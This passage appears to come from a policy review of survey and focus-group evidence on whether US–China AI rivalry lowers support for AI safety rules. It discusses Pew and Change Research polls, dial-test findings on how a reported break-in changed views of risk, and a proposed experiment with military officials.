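This is weak evidence against the idea that rivalry reduces support for AI safety. Even the comparison group had first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning, so the experiment could measure the effect of an extra message but not of mentioning China at all. Its questions were also about national policy, not a fault in a particular AI.

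Recent polls show that many Americans want both safety and a lead over China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of respondents in a July 2026 survey said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But in an April poll by Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Making people choose between the two shows which they prefer, but not whether mentioning China changed their answer.

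The Hugging Face break-in seems to have made warnings more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard messages about AI risk in July and August. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of the break-in, and both groups found catastrophic risks more plausible. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the break-in may not explain the whole difference.

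Some conservative men in these groups worried that American rules would not restrain China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement rather than no rules for America. Leaders might reason differently, since they would have to keep such an agreement while their own forces were fighting. An experiment closer to the disputed case would give officials the same test reports about their own army's AI, some of them false, and tell half the officials that an enemy was ahead. It could show whether being told this changed how much evidence they demanded, how well they judged it, or both.
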